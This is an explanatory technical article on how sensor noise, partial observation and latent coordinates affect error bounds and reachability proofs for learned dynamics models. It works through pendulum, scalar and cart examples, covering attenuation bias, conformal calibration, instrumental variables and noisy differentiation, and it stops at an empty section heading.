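# Measurement noise, partial observation and latent states when bounding the error of learned dynamics models

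## Sensor readings, states and the error of a learned model

A learned dynamics model is a function, fitted to recorded data, that predicts how a physical system changes over time. Engineers fit such models to robots, vehicles and chemical reactors whose equations are unknown or too laborious to write down. They use the models to plan actions or to prove that the system will stay out of danger. Such a proof applies to the physical system only if someone can bound the difference between the model's dynamics and the real ones, and the evidence for that bound comes from sensors. Sensor readings contain noise and leave out quantities that matter. Some sensors produce data, such as images, that a neural network has to compress before anyone can fit a dynamics model to it.

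### Dynamical systems, neural ODEs and reachable sets

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule for how the state changes. The true state, written x, is the list of physical quantities that determine how the system evolves. For a swinging pendulum these are its angle and its angular velocity. In discrete time the rule gives the state one step later,

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ),

where k counts the steps and u is the input, such as a motor command. In continuous time the rule gives the rate of change, dx/dt = f(x, u), and f then goes by the name of vector field, because it attaches a direction and a speed to every state. A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network. The design dates from 2018. To make a prediction, a numerical solver starts at an initial state and follows the network's output forward in time. From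 here on f denotes the true dynamics and g the learned ones.

Reachability analysis computes the set of all states that a system can enter from a given set of starting states, inputs and disturbances, whereas a simulation follows only one trajectory. The exact set can rarely be computed, so software computes a larger one, called an over-approximation. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, call such a set sound if it contains every state that the model can reach. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the model is safe. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the model may never enter them.

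Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, bound the solution of dx/dt = x² when x starts at some value z between 1 and 1.25. They guess that for an eighth of a time unit the solution stays within 1/8 of the polynomial z + z²t. To check this, they substitute the whole tube around the polynomial into the right-hand side and integrate. The result differs from the polynomial by between −3/64 and 21/256, which is within the guessed ±1/8, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the solution lies in the tube too. x therefore stays below 1.58 during that time and cannot reach a hazard at 1.6. Software can get this step wrong. Qian and Platzer found soundness bugs in two existing implementations, and they propose that reachability tools output proofs for a separate program to check.

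Suppose instead that the physical system obeys dx/dt = 1.5x². Starting from 1.25, it reaches 1.63 in the same time and passes through the hazard. The proof is correct for dx/dt = x², but it does not apply to this system.

In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) present a planner that draws a box around the estimated state and propagates the box through the learned network. They tested it on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block. The box accounts for error in the starting state but not for error in the model, which introduces new error into the prediction at every later step. As they acknowledge, their guarantees therefore hold "with respect to the learned dynamics", and they suggest adding calibrated bounds on the model error.

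### How an error in the model grows

Let d be the distance between the true and the predicted state at the start, and let e be a bound on the vector-field error, the distance between f and g at the same true state. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of g, meaning a number such that the outputs of g at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between those states. After a time t, the true and the predicted state are at most

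d·exp(Lt) + (e/L)(exp(Lt) − 1)

apart. This is a form of Grönwall's inequality, and Howard (2025), in *The Gronwall Inequality*, gives a short proof. Write x for the true state and p for the predicted one. The gap between them widens at a rate of at most ‖f(x) − g(p)‖. Adding and subtracting g(x) splits this into ‖f(x) − g(x)‖, which is at most e, and ‖g(x) − g(p)‖, which is at most L times the gap. A gap that grows no faster than e + L·gap obeys the formula. (For L = 0 the bound becomes d + et.) In discrete time each step multiplies the old gap by at most L and adds at most e, so errors compound in the same way.

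Howard's proof requires a Lipschitz constant for only one of the two equations, so L can come from the network, whose weights can be inspected, and f need not be Lipschitz. But e has to bound the gap between f and g along the true trajectory, so an error measured at predicted states or noisy readings can't be used as e directly. Mathlib's *Grönwall's inequality*, a version that the proof checker Lean has verified, includes a form for bounds that hold only in some region. This form requires both solutions to stay in that region.

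The exponential makes the bound weak over long times. A frictionless pendulum one metre long, with angle θ and angular velocity ω, obeys dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −9.81 sin θ, which has a Lipschitz constant of 9.81. For a learned model with the same constant, an exact initial state and e = 0.01, the bound is 0.0017 after a tenth of a second and 18.6 after one second. An angle of 18.6 radians is almost three full turns. Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, give the example of L = 5 over two time units, where the factor exp(10), about 22,000, makes the bound "practically useless". They instead work through short time intervals, enclose the solution in a small region for each, and use a matrix of Lipschitz constants valid only in that region. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test equation, this gave certified bounds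 between 0.016 and 0.23 over one time unit, while the errors against a numerical reference solution were between 0.0002 and 0.0012. The bounds were still about 34 to 363 times as large as the errors, depending on the stiffness of the equation.

Reachability analysis can also use e directly. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) add to the network g a disturbance that can take any value up to a fixed size at any moment. The true motion satisfies dx/dt = g(x) + (f(x) − g(x)), so if f(x) − g(x) never exceeds that size in the region of interest, every true trajectory there is also a trajectory of the disturbed network. If the disturbed network is safe, the original system is therefore safe too, and this argument needs no Lipschitz constant.

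The bound on the model's error, f − g, must hold at every state in the region. Abate and colleagues start from a known formula for f, so a solver can search the whole region for states where the bound fails and return any it finds for retraining. For a physical system, there is no formula to search, only a finite number of measurements. Mukherjee and colleagues show that such measurements alone can't establish the bound. They construct functions that are zero at every point in an evenly spaced set of test points but rise to 1 between them. Bounding the error between test points therefore requires an assumption about how fast f − g can vary.

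### Noise in the motion and noise in the reading

Even at the test points nobody measures f itself. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Set-based State Estimation for Unknown Dynamical Systems from Noisy Output Data*, describe the situation with two equations:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

yₖ = h(xₖ) + vₖ

Here y is the reading and h the sensor map, which says what a perfect sensor would return in a given state. The disturbance w is process noise and v is measurement noise. A gust of wind against the pendulum is process noise: it changes the angular velocity, and every later state inherits the change. If the sensor misjudges the angle, that is measurement noise, and the pendulum swings on as before. (A controller that acts on the bad reading will pass the mistake on to the motion, but through the input u, which the log records.)

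A proof should therefore treat w and v differently. A reachable set must include the effects of w because the wind moves the true state, so Abate and colleagues make their added disturbance large enough to cover both model error and process noise. Widening the set at every step for v as well would only add states that the system never visits.

Measurement noise matters earlier, when e is estimated. Model error, the difference between f and g at the same true state, is not observed. One can instead compute the residual, which is the new reading minus the model's prediction from earlier readings. The residual combines the model error with the process noise and the noise in both the new reading and the earlier readings used for the prediction, and these can cancel. If a model predicts an angle of 0.50 radians from a correct starting state, the pendulum moves undisturbed to 0.53 and the sensor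 returns 0.50, the residual is zero but the model error is 0.03. Noise in the earlier readings also biases the fitted model, a problem statisticians call errors-in-variables. Mukherjee and colleagues use "residual" differently, for the amount by which a network fails to satisfy a known differential equation, and that quantity does not involve sensor readings.

Inferring model error from residuals requires an assumption about the noise. The usual choices are a hard limit on its size or a probability distribution, which may be unbounded. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for process noise alone, with exact measurements of the state. The system has the form xₖ₊₁ = θ·φ(xₖ, uₖ) + wₖ, where φ is a known function, θ is an unknown matrix and wₖ is the process noise. Given a hard limit on w, one can discard every θ that would have required a larger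 disturbance to produce the data. The remaining values of θ form the consistency set, which is certain to contain the true θ if the limit is correct.

With Gaussian noise, no θ is strictly impossible. Brändle and colleagues instead bound the average spread of the noise over the whole record, with a probability chosen in advance, and keep every θ compatible with that bound. The resulting set contains the true θ with at least the chosen probability, and under further conditions on the data it shrinks towards the true θ as the record grows. It can shrink because the disturbances are independent of one another. A disturbance equal to a fixed matrix times φ(xₖ, uₖ) at every step would look exactly like a different θ, however long the record. If the assumed spread is too high, the set may never shrink to a single θ, but if it is too low, the set ends up empty, which at least makes the error detectable.

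A similar step is possible for measurement noise, but only if its distribution is known. Pantazis and Chong draw synthetic noise records from that distribution and take the largest value that occurs. With 1,000 records, their formula gives at most a 0.7% chance that a new record exceeds that value, with 99.9% confidence.

### A pendulum on film

Suppose now that the only sensor is a camera pointed at the pendulum. This is a case of partial observation, because a single frame shows the angle but not the angular velocity. A pendulum swinging left through the bottom looks the same as one swinging right. Pantazis and Chong analyze this problem for a linear sensor, y = Cx + v with a known matrix C. If C sends some nonzero vector q to zero, then x, x + q and x + 1000q all give the same noiseless reading. They prove that the set of states inferred from the sensor map alone is then unbounded, unless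 something else limits which states are possible. They avoid the problem by assuming that different states always give different noiseless readings.

Another solution is to combine readings from different times. A second frame, taken a thirtieth of a second later, shows which way the pendulum is moving and roughly how fast. A system is observable if the history of its readings and inputs determines its true state. For the pendulum, this depends on knowing that angular velocity is the rate of change of the angle. If the law for the unmeasured variable is unknown, several laws may fit the same readings.

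A frame of 64 by 64 grey pixels contains 4,096 numbers, far more than the two that describe the pendulum. A trained encoder network therefore compresses two successive frames into a short list of numbers, the latent state z. A neural ODE moves z forward in time, and a decoder turns the result into a predicted frame. Rahman, Drgoňa and colleagues (2022) use a similar arrangement in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Nonlinear System Identification*. One network maps the first reading and input to a latent state, and a linear map converts the latent state back to readings. One of their test systems is a simulated pendulum, with readings of angle, velocity and acceleration instead of video frames. They tried latent states with one, five and ten coordinates per output, so the pendulum, with three outputs and two physical state variables, had up to thirty latent coordinates.

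Latent coordinates have no fixed unit. Dividing the encoder's output by 100 and adjusting the latent model and decoder to match leaves the predicted frames unchanged but makes every latent error 100 times smaller. Converting a latent error of 0.01 into an error bound in degrees therefore requires a bound on how much the map from latent states to physical states stretches distances. For some encoders, no such map exists. An encoder that receives only a single frame gives the same latent state z to a pendulum hanging still and to one swinging through the bottom. A set of true states that share a latent state is called a fiber.

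### Three questions for every error bound

The growth bound requires the error f − g at true states. A test that feeds a noisy reading into the model evaluates g at a state the pendulum was never in, so the bound must also include the difference between g at that state and g at the true state.

The numerical value of a model's error depends on the coordinates used to express it. For a pendulum, two pixels, 0.03 radians and 0.1 latent units may all describe the same mistake. If the pendulum must not hit a wall at 1.2 radians, someone has to map the wall's position into latent space before the latent model can be used to check for a collision. The pendulum's safety then depends on that map as well as on the latent model.

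The error bound depends on what is assumed about the measurement noise. Assuming that readings are never off by more than one pixel gives a bound that holds without exception, as long as the assumption is true, while assuming Gaussian noise with a spread of one pixel gives a bound that holds with a stated probability. Readings can sometimes refute such an assumption, for example when the consistency set is empty, but they cannot confirm that the next frame will satisfy it.

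## A scalar system read by a noisy sensor

A system with a single state variable is enough to show how sensor noise distorts a learned model. Let

xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + wₖ

yₖ = xₖ + vₖ,

where x might be the deviation of a room's temperature from its set point, in degrees. A tenth of the deviation disappears at every step, while draughts and sunshine (the process noise w) add new deviations. Both w and v are Gaussian with mean zero, and each value is independent of all the others. The process noise has a variance, or average squared size, of 0.19, which keeps the variance of x at 0.81 + 0.19 = 1. The measurement noise v has variance 0.25, so a typical reading is off by half a degree.

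An engineer who does not know the 0.9 fits a model g(y) = ay by least squares, which means choosing the slope a that minimizes the average of (yₖ₊₁ − ayₖ)². With unlimited data, this slope is the average of yₖ₊₁yₖ divided by the average of yₖ². In the numerator the noise terms are independent of everything they multiply, so they average out and leave 0.9. In the denominator the noise multiplies itself and adds its own variance:

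a = 0.9/(1 + 0.25) = 0.72.

Statisticians call this attenuation bias. The noise in a high reading tends to be positive, so when the reading is 1, the true state averages 0.8 and the next true state averages 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

In general the slope shrinks by the factor 1/(1 + s²), where s is the typical size of the input noise divided by the typical spread of the true inputs. The slope is 1% too low for s = 0.1, 10% too low for s = 0.33 and 50% too low for s = 1 (Ting, 2025, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*). The factor does not depend on the amount of data, so a longer record only brings the estimate closer to 0.72. Noise in the output, here yₖ₊₁, adds scatter but no bias.

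### Smaller residuals from the wrong model

The usual check is to compute residuals on held-out readings. For a slope a, the average squared residual is 1.25 − 1.8a + 1.25a², which is 0.602 for the learned slope of 0.72 and 0.6425 for the true slope of 0.9. The wrong model therefore does better on held-out data, and a larger test set makes its advantage clearer. A slope of 0.72 is the best for predicting the next reading from the current one, but a safety proof concerns the true state.

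The difference grows when the model runs for several steps. From a true state of 1, the learned model predicts 0.72⁸ = 0.07 after eight steps, while the true mean is 0.9⁸ = 0.43. A proof about the learned model would show that the expected deviation falls below 0.1 within eight steps, but the real system takes 22. The learned model also underestimates the effect of a lasting disturbance. If a heater left on by mistake adds 0.1 degrees per step, the model's mean settles at 0.1/0.28 = 0.36 and the real one at 0.1/0.1 = 1, so a bound of 0.5 proved for the model's mean would not hold for the real system.

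Testing over longer horizons can reveal the mistake. The best forecast of a reading j steps ahead is 0.8 × 0.9ʲ times the current reading, so the noise should shrink the forecast only once, but the learned model shrinks it again at every step. Two steps ahead, the learned model is still slightly better than the true model, with an average squared error of 0.746 against 0.758. Three steps ahead, the true model is better, at 0.851 against 0.880. Fitting the slope to eight-step predictions instead gives 0.875, much closer to the true 0.9 but still too low.

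### What a small residual can hide

A proof that has to hold without exception needs limits instead of averages. Suppose that the sensor error never exceeds n, that the process noise never exceeds W, and that M is a Lipschitz constant of the one-step model g. The residual is r = yₖ₊₁ − g(yₖ), and the new reading is f(xₖ) + wₖ + vₖ₊₁. Adding and subtracting g(xₖ) gives

r = [f(xₖ) − g(xₖ)] + wₖ + vₖ₊₁ + [g(xₖ) − g(xₖ + vₖ)].

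The terms are, in order, the model error at the unseen true state, the process noise, the new sensor error, and the effect of the old sensor error through the model. That last effect is at most Mn, so

|f(xₖ) − g(xₖ)| ≤ |r| + n(1 + M) + W.

The residual can therefore be zero even when the model error is n(1 + M) + W. With n = 0.1, W = 0.05 and the learned slope of 0.72, this is 0.222. For example, if the true state is 1 and the disturbance is −0.05, the next state is 0.85. If the sensor reads these states as 1.042 and 0.75, the model predicts 0.72 × 1.042 = 0.75, so the residual is zero even though the model error at the true state is 0.18.

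Averaging many residuals does not reduce the amount of model error that noise can hide, because under these assumptions the sensor may err in the same direction every time. But a record that includes larger deviations can help if f is known to be linear. At a true state of 3, the model error is 0.54 and the residual must be at least 0.318. The section "Reachable sets computed from noisy state data" uses this idea to find all models consistent with a whole record.

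The W in the inequality accounts for a disturbance that may have masked the model error during the test. A reachability calculation has to add W again to account for later disturbances.

The inequality bounds the error at xₖ, and nobody knows where xₖ is, except that it lies within n of the reading. Stating the bound at the reading itself requires a further constant D, a limit on how fast f − g can vary:

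|f(yₖ) − g(yₖ)| ≤ |r| + n(1 + M) + W + Dn.

Unlike M, D depends on the unknown f, so it has to come from an assumption about the physics. If a Lipschitz constant F of f is available, a shorter method is to replace M with F in the original inequality, because f(xₖ) and f(yₖ) differ by at most Fn. In the example, D is 0.18 and F is 0.9, and both methods give 0.24 when the residual is zero.

### What a calibrated residual covers

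Conformal prediction uses ranked residuals instead of hard limits. The engineer collects N pairs of successive readings that were not used to fit the model, sorts their absolute residuals from smallest to largest, and sets q to the residual with rank 0.9(N + 1), rounded up. If a new pair and the collected pairs are all drawn independently from the same distribution, the new pair's absolute residual is at most q with a probability of at least 90%. Successive steps of one run depend on each other, so the simplest way to meet this condition is to take one pair from each of many separate runs.

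This guarantee places the next reading within q of the prediction but does not test the slope. For the scalar system with many calibration pairs, q is about 1.28 for the learned model and 1.32 for the true one, so calibration also gives the wrong model the smaller bound.

If the sensor error never exceeds n, the margin becomes q + n for the next true state and q + n(1 + M) + W for the model error. Both bounds hold with 90% probability for a state drawn in the same way as those in the calibration runs, but a reachability proof must also cover states that those runs rarely visited.

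The extra margin for the next true state can be unnecessary when more is known about the noise. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) prove in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* that intervals calibrated on noisy outputs also cover the noiseless outputs under certain conditions. For intervals based on the size of the residual, the conditions are that the model predicts the average noisy output for each input and that the noise spreads the outputs further around that average. Both conditions hold for the learned slope of 0.72, and its interval of ±1.28 contains the next true state about 97% of the time. Einbinder and colleagues also prove that, for any noise that changes the outputs, there is some way of scoring errors for which calibrating on noisy data lowers the coverage, so the result does not hold in general.

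A constant offset is a simple case where the conditions fail. If the sensor always reads one degree too high and the engineer fits an intercept along with the slope, the residuals are the same as they would be without the offset. The interval still covers 90% of readings, but it contains the true state only 68% of the time.

Intervals that cover too much are safe but wider than necessary, and *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) uses the noise level to narrow them. With the correct level, the intervals were almost as narrow as those calibrated on clean data. They stayed too wide when the assumed level was too low, and became too narrow to reach the target coverage when it was too high. When a safety claim relies on this correction, overstating the noise is therefore the dangerous mistake, whereas in the worst-case inequality it only loosens the bound.

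### Instrumental variables and bias compensation

Two classical methods recover the true slope from the same noisy readings. To see how they work, write the system in terms of readings alone:

yₖ₊₁ = 0.9yₖ + (wₖ + vₖ₊₁ − 0.9vₖ).

Least squares does not recover 0.9 because the bracket and yₖ both contain vₖ and are therefore correlated. Their average product is −0.9 × 0.25 = −0.225, and dividing this by the variance of the readings, 1.25, gives the bias of −0.18.

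The method of instrumental variables uses an instrument, a quantity correlated with yₖ but not with the bracket. *Sample Efficient Algorithms for Linear System Identification under Noisy Observations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the previous reading, yₖ₋₁. Multiplying both sides of the equation by yₖ₋₁ and averaging over the record removes the bracket, because none of its noise affected yₖ₋₁. The slope is then the average of yₖ₊₁yₖ₋₁ divided by the average of yₖyₖ₋₁, which can be calculated without knowing the size of the noise. With unlimited data these averages are 0.81 and 0.9, so the slope is 0.9.

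The estimate requires a denominator well away from zero. If the true slope were 0.05, the previous reading would carry almost no information about the current one, and small random errors in the denominator would greatly change the estimate. For a system with several state variables, the slope becomes a matrix A, and Zhang and colleagues assume A is invertible.

Bias compensation corrects the shrinkage in the least-squares slope using an estimate of the noise variance. Dividing that estimate by the average squared reading gives the share of the readings' variance that is due to noise, here 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The corrected slope is 0.72/(1 − 0.2) = 0.9. The result is sensitive to the assumed noise variance. Assuming 0.15 gives a slope of 0.82, while assuming 0.35 gives a slope of exactly 1, at which deviations never die out.

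Zhang and colleagues prove error bounds for both methods on a finite record of T steps. Their system is linear, with d state variables, m inputs and a noisy reading of every state variable. With a probability chosen in advance, the instrumental-variable estimate is off by at most a constant times √((d + m)/T), provided that T exceeds a threshold that grows like d(d + m)². Quadrupling T halves the error bound, which is the best known rate even for noise-free readings. The proof assumes a stable system whose inputs can steer every state variable, and the constant grows as A gets closer to being non-invertible. They note that the results extend, with minor changes, to systems without inputs, such as the scalar example.

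Bias compensation has the same rate plus a term proportional to the error in the assumed noise covariance. More data does not remove that term, but stronger inputs reduce it. The method works even when A is not invertible, but the inputs must be strong relative to the measurement noise.

In simulations with 20 state variables, the errors of both methods converged to zero, while least squares stayed biased. Both methods converged much faster than the Ho–Kalman method, a standard unbiased approach that first has to estimate many more parameters describing how inputs affect later readings.

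The theorems do not give a number an engineer could use in a safety proof, because they contain unspecified constants and properties of the unknown system. For the scalar system, a large-sample calculation gives a typical slope error of about 0.7/√T for instrumental variables, or about 0.02 with 1,000 readings. This means a model error of at most 0.06 over true states between −3 and 3. The model error has no n(1 + M) term because averaging has removed the noise, but the calculation relies on f being exactly linear.

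Kuang and Lin (2025), in *Instrumental variables system identification with $L^p$ consistency*, extend instrumental variables to nonlinear systems. They split a record into its even and odd samples and use each half to estimate the state at the same times between samples. The two estimates have independent noise, so one can serve as the input and the other as the instrument. The noise adds nothing on average to the product of the two estimates, whereas it would add its variance to the square of either one. The dynamics can be nonlinear in the state but must be a weighted sum of known functions with unknown weights, which excludes an ordinary neural network.

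On the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic test case, their method cut the bias of the weights from 2.4% to 0.02% in continuous time and from 1.5% to 0.003% in discrete time. The estimates varied more from one noisy record to the next, by 0.80% instead of 0.52% in continuous time, but their overall error was still a third that of least squares.

### Neural networks and neural operators

Neural networks are also subject to attenuation, even though they can represent far more functions than a straight line can. Patel, Manickam and colleagues (2022), in *Error-in-variables modelling for operator learning*, showed this for neural operators, networks that map one function to another, such as the temperature along a rod now to the temperature a moment later. They first derived the best linear operator for unlimited data with noisy inputs. It equals the average product of true outputs and inputs,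 multiplied by the inverse of a matrix formed by adding the noise variance to the diagonal of the true inputs' covariance matrix. With one input, this is the formula 0.9/(1 + 0.25).

They also state an upper limit on the size of this operator, found by dividing by the norm of that matrix, but this limit does not hold in general. With two independent inputs of variance 1 and 0.01, true slopes of 1 and 10 and a noise variance of 0.01, the learned operator has norm 5, while their formula gives a limit of only 0.99. Dividing by the matrix's smallest eigenvalue instead gives a valid limit, which also falls as the noise grows.

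The experiments used the Burgers operator, which squares a function and takes its derivative. A network was trained on noisy pairs of inputs and outputs, then applied to 1,000 noiseless test functions of norm 1. The network's largest output had norm 4.42, compared with 12.45 for the true operator, and the average norms were 2.40 and 7.75. Weight decay and dropout, two common remedies for overfitting, did not solve the problem.

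The correction passes the noisy input through a filter that removes fast variations, and fits the filter and the network together. It recovered the operator with noise up to about 0.6 times as strong as the signal. At higher noise levels, the fitted filter stopped smoothing. Limiting the frequencies the filter could let through made the method work even with noise about 1.6 times as strong as the signal.

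The correction made little difference on the chaotic, time-dependent Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Both the corrected and the uncorrected networks failed when trained to predict two or four steps ahead, and both succeeded when trained to predict eight. Patel and colleagues suggest that attenuation matters less here because this equation smooths its input, while the Burgers operator takes a derivative. The longer horizon may also have helped, as it does in the scalar system, where fitting to eight-step predictions raises the slope from 0.72 to 0.875.

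Newer studies confirm that more data does not solve the problem. Ting trained a network with more than 4,000 parameters on data from the line y = 2x with noisy inputs, and its predictions shrank by the same factor as those of linear regression. Changing the weight decay strength had no effect. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for image-analysis networks that receive a noisy measurement of a second variable as a control. The remaining bias levelled off as the amount of data grew.

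Ting's correction estimates the true input of every training example together with the network's weights. The training loss penalizes the gap between predicted and observed outputs and the gap between estimated and observed inputs, each divided by the corresponding noise variance. When the noise was as large as the spread of the inputs, an ordinary network recovered half of the true slope and the corrected one nearly all of it. With three correlated inputs at the same noise level, the corrected network recovered 0.7 of the true slope and an ordinary one 0.2. If the assumed input noise is too small, some of the bias remains, and if it is too large, the method can overcorrect.

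Ting worked on astronomical data, where inputs and outputs are separate measurements. In a dynamical system, each reading is the output of one step and the input of the next, so the method has to estimate one state per time step and use it in both roles. *Overcoming error-in-variable problem in data-driven model discovery by orthogonal distance regression* (Fung, 2025) does this for differential equations built from a list of candidate terms. The estimated states have to stay close to the readings and approximately satisfy the equation. Requiring them to satisfy it exactly fails on long chaotic records, because tiny numerical errors grow until the computed trajectory can't fit the data. The method reliably recovered the Lorenz equations at noise levels up to 30%.

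For neural ODEs, *A Weak Penalty Neural ODE for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2025) adds a training penalty that compares the model with weighted averages of the data over short periods, which filters out part of the noise. Fung points out that such averaging assumes the signal changes slowly compared with the sampling rate. Kuang and Lin warn that filtering alone is not enough because the remaining noise still biases the fit.

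### What each method assumes about the noise

| Method | Assumption about the noise | What the engineer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case inequality | Never exceeds fixed limits; may be biased or correlated over time | Both limits, n and W |
| Calibrated residual | Same distribution in calibration and in use | A noise bound, if the claim concerns true states |
| Instrumental variables (Zhang and colleagues) | Gaussian or similarly thin-tailed, mean zero, independent over time | A stable linear system with an invertible matrix |
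| Bias compensation (Zhang and colleagues) | Gaussian or similarly thin-tailed, mean zero, independent over time | The covariance of the measurement noise |
| Even and odd samples (Kuang and Lin) | Thin-tailed, mean zero, independent over time; no process noise | The functions that make up the dynamics |
| Filter fitted with the network (Patel and colleagues) | Gaussian and independent at every point, on top of a smooth signal | A frequency limit when the noise is strong |
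| Estimated true inputs (Ting) | Gaussian; input noise independent of output noise | The sizes of the input and output noise |
| Estimated states (Fung) | Gaussian, mean zero, independent over time | Readings of every state variable and a list of candidate terms |

Independence over time is easy to violate. A thermometer that reacts slowly or warms up in sunlight will make similar errors at successive steps. Suppose the noise in the scalar system keeps its variance of 0.25, but errors one step apart have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step. Least squares then gives a slope of 0.82. Instrumental variables give 0.85, because the noise in the previous reading is now correlated with the noise in the current one. Bias compensation, even with the correct variance, gives 1.025, so deviations in the model grow without limit.

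Older readings make better instruments here, because the correlation in the noise fades faster than the correlation in the state. The reading from five steps earlier gives a slope of 0.895, though this estimate varies more from record to record. Comparing instruments of different ages also tests whether the noise is independent. In a linear system with independent noise, they should all give the same slope apart from chance, so if the estimates keep rising with the age of the instrument, the noise is probably correlated.

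## Estimating velocity from noisy position readings

A discrete-time model predicts the next state, which a sensor can measure with some noise, while a neural ODE predicts a rate of change, which most sensors do not measure. An engineer has to estimate that rate from readings taken at different times, and this step can greatly amplify the noise.

A cart moves along a straight track. Its motor follows velocity commands imperfectly, so its velocity is an unknown function of its position x and the command u: dx/dt = f(x, u). A sensor measures the position to within n, and the cart's acceleration never exceeds M.

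The forward difference (y(t + h) − y(t))/h estimates the velocity at time t from two readings h seconds apart. The two readings may err by n in opposite directions, which changes the estimate by up to 2n/h. The velocity may also change in the meantime. After s seconds it differs from its starting value by at most Ms, so its average over the whole step differs from that value by at most Mh/2. Together,

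error ≤ 2n/h + Mh/2.

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal. This happens at h = 2√(n/M), where the bound is 2√(nM). For n = 1 mm and M = 10 m/s², the best step is 0.02 s and the bound is 0.2 m/s. A step of 0.001 s gives 2 m/s, and a step of 0.1 s gives 0.52 m/s.

To bound the model error, let r be the estimated velocity minus the model's output g(y, u), and let L be a Lipschitz constant of g with respect to position. Then

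|f(x, u) − g(x, u)| ≤ |r| + 2√(nM) + Ln.

Even a model that matches the estimated velocity exactly may therefore be wrong by 0.2 m/s. If the error is 0.2 m/s at every state and L = 1 per second, the growth bound from the first section gives a position error of up to 0.34 m after one second.

### A floor that faster sampling does not lower

Suppose that every reading so far has been exactly zero. The cart may have stood at −1 mm until 0.02 s ago and then accelerated at 10 m/s². In that case it is now at +1 mm and moving at 0.2 m/s. The mirror image of this motion ends at −0.2 m/s. Both motions stay within 1 mm of zero, so both could have produced these readings at any sampling rate, and any estimate of the current velocity is wrong by at least 0.2 m/s for one of them.

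*Differentiator for Noisy Sampled Signals with Best Worst-Case Accuracy* (Haimovich, Seeber and colleagues, 2021) proves that no method using only past readings can have a worst-case error below 2√(nM). It also gives a method that has the smallest possible worst-case error at any sampling rate. The method uses linear programming to find the highest and lowest current velocities compatible with the readings and the two limits, and returns the midpoint of that interval. Half the interval's width is a guaranteed error bound for that record. For the cart, readings more than 0.02 s old cannot improve the worst case, though they may narrow the interval in a given record. A standard linear differentiator, tuned as well as possible, has a worst-case error of 2.43√(nM).

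The guarantee depends on both M and n. If the cart hits a buffer and briefly decelerates at 200 m/s², the interval may miss the true velocity. *Deterministically Optimal Robust Exact Differentiators of Arbitrary Order*, a 2026 paper that extends the theory to higher derivatives, shows that any differentiator with the best worst-case error needs the ratio of the noise limit to the derivative limit. For the cart, this ratio determines the best step.

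An engineer analysing a finished record can also use later readings. The central difference (y(t + h) − y(t − h))/(2h) has an error of at most n/h + Mh/2, which lowers the floor to √(2nM), or 0.14 m/s. Again, no method can do better, because a cart that accelerates from rest at −1 mm, passes zero at 0.14 m/s and brakes to a stop at +1 mm could produce only zero readings.

If the motor responds to force commands instead, velocity becomes part of the state and the neural ODE must also return the acceleration. The second difference (y(t + h) − 2y(t) + y(t − h))/h² estimates the acceleration with an error of at most 4n/h² + Jh/3, where J is the maximum rate at which the acceleration can change. For J = 100 m/s³, a step of 0.062 s minimizes this bound at 3.1 m/s², almost a third of the cart's maximum acceleration.

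Random, independent noise is easier to deal with. Dividing the difference between two successive readings by the time step h still gives a poor estimate of velocity. *Weak-Form Recovery of Stochastic Generators* (2026) points out that the variance of this estimate grows as 1/h² as h shrinks. But fitting a straight line to many readings averages the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 mm, the slope of a line through the last 0.02 s of readings has a random error of about 0.04 m/s at 1,000 readings per second and 0.004 m/s at 100,000. The slope also lags behind the current velocity by up to 0.1 m/s, but with more readings the engineer can shorten the window to reduce the lag. With the best window length for each sampling rate, sampling a hundred times faster cuts the combined error from noise and lag by about 60%.

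### Fitting trajectories instead of derivatives

Average velocities are much easier to measure. Two readings a second apart give the cart's average velocity over that second to within 2 mm/s, even in the worst case. Several training methods therefore compare the model with the data over longer periods.

Fitting derivatives means minimizing the sum of

|(yₖ₊₁ − yₖ)/h − g(yₖ)|²

over the record. Fitting trajectories means solving dp/dt = g(p) from some starting state and minimizing the sum of |yₖ − p(tₖ)|². The second loss never divides the noise by h.

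The first loss also has attenuation bias, which gets worse as the step shrinks. For dx/dt = −x, a mean squared state of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, fitting derivatives gives a coefficient of about −2 when h = 0.01 and −11 when h = 0.001, instead of −1. *WGFINNs* (2026) analyses the same kind of scalar linear system and calls the dependence on step size and noise a fundamental limitation of such losses.

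Trajectory fitting needs a starting state. As *A Weak Penalty Neural ODE for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* describes, the standard procedure starts from a recorded state and predicts the states after it. If that state is a noisy reading, its error affects the whole prediction, so some methods fit the starting state along with the network. (The section "Latent ODEs fitted to sparse and irregular records" covers starting states that are latent.)

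A good trajectory fit implies an error bound, but a large one. Suppose the fitted trajectory stays within 1 mm of closely spaced readings and its acceleration, like the cart's, never exceeds 10 m/s². The fitted and true trajectories are then at most 2 mm apart, and their accelerations differ by at most 20 m/s². By the argument for the central difference, their velocities differ by at most √(2 × 0.002 × 20) = 0.28 m/s away from the ends of the record. Comparing f and g at the same position adds L times 2 mm to this bound.

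This bound applies only along the recorded path. *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems* (2025) gives an example of a failure elsewhere. A network trained through a fourth-order Runge–Kutta solver, a standard numerical method, fitted closely sampled data accurately, but solving the learned equation more precisely showed that its trajectories spread outwards, while the true system loses energy. The training had fitted the network and solver together. A trajectory fit also constrains only the values of g along the path, not how g changes to either side of it, which determines whether nearby trajectories converge or diverge.

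### Denoising and learning at the same time

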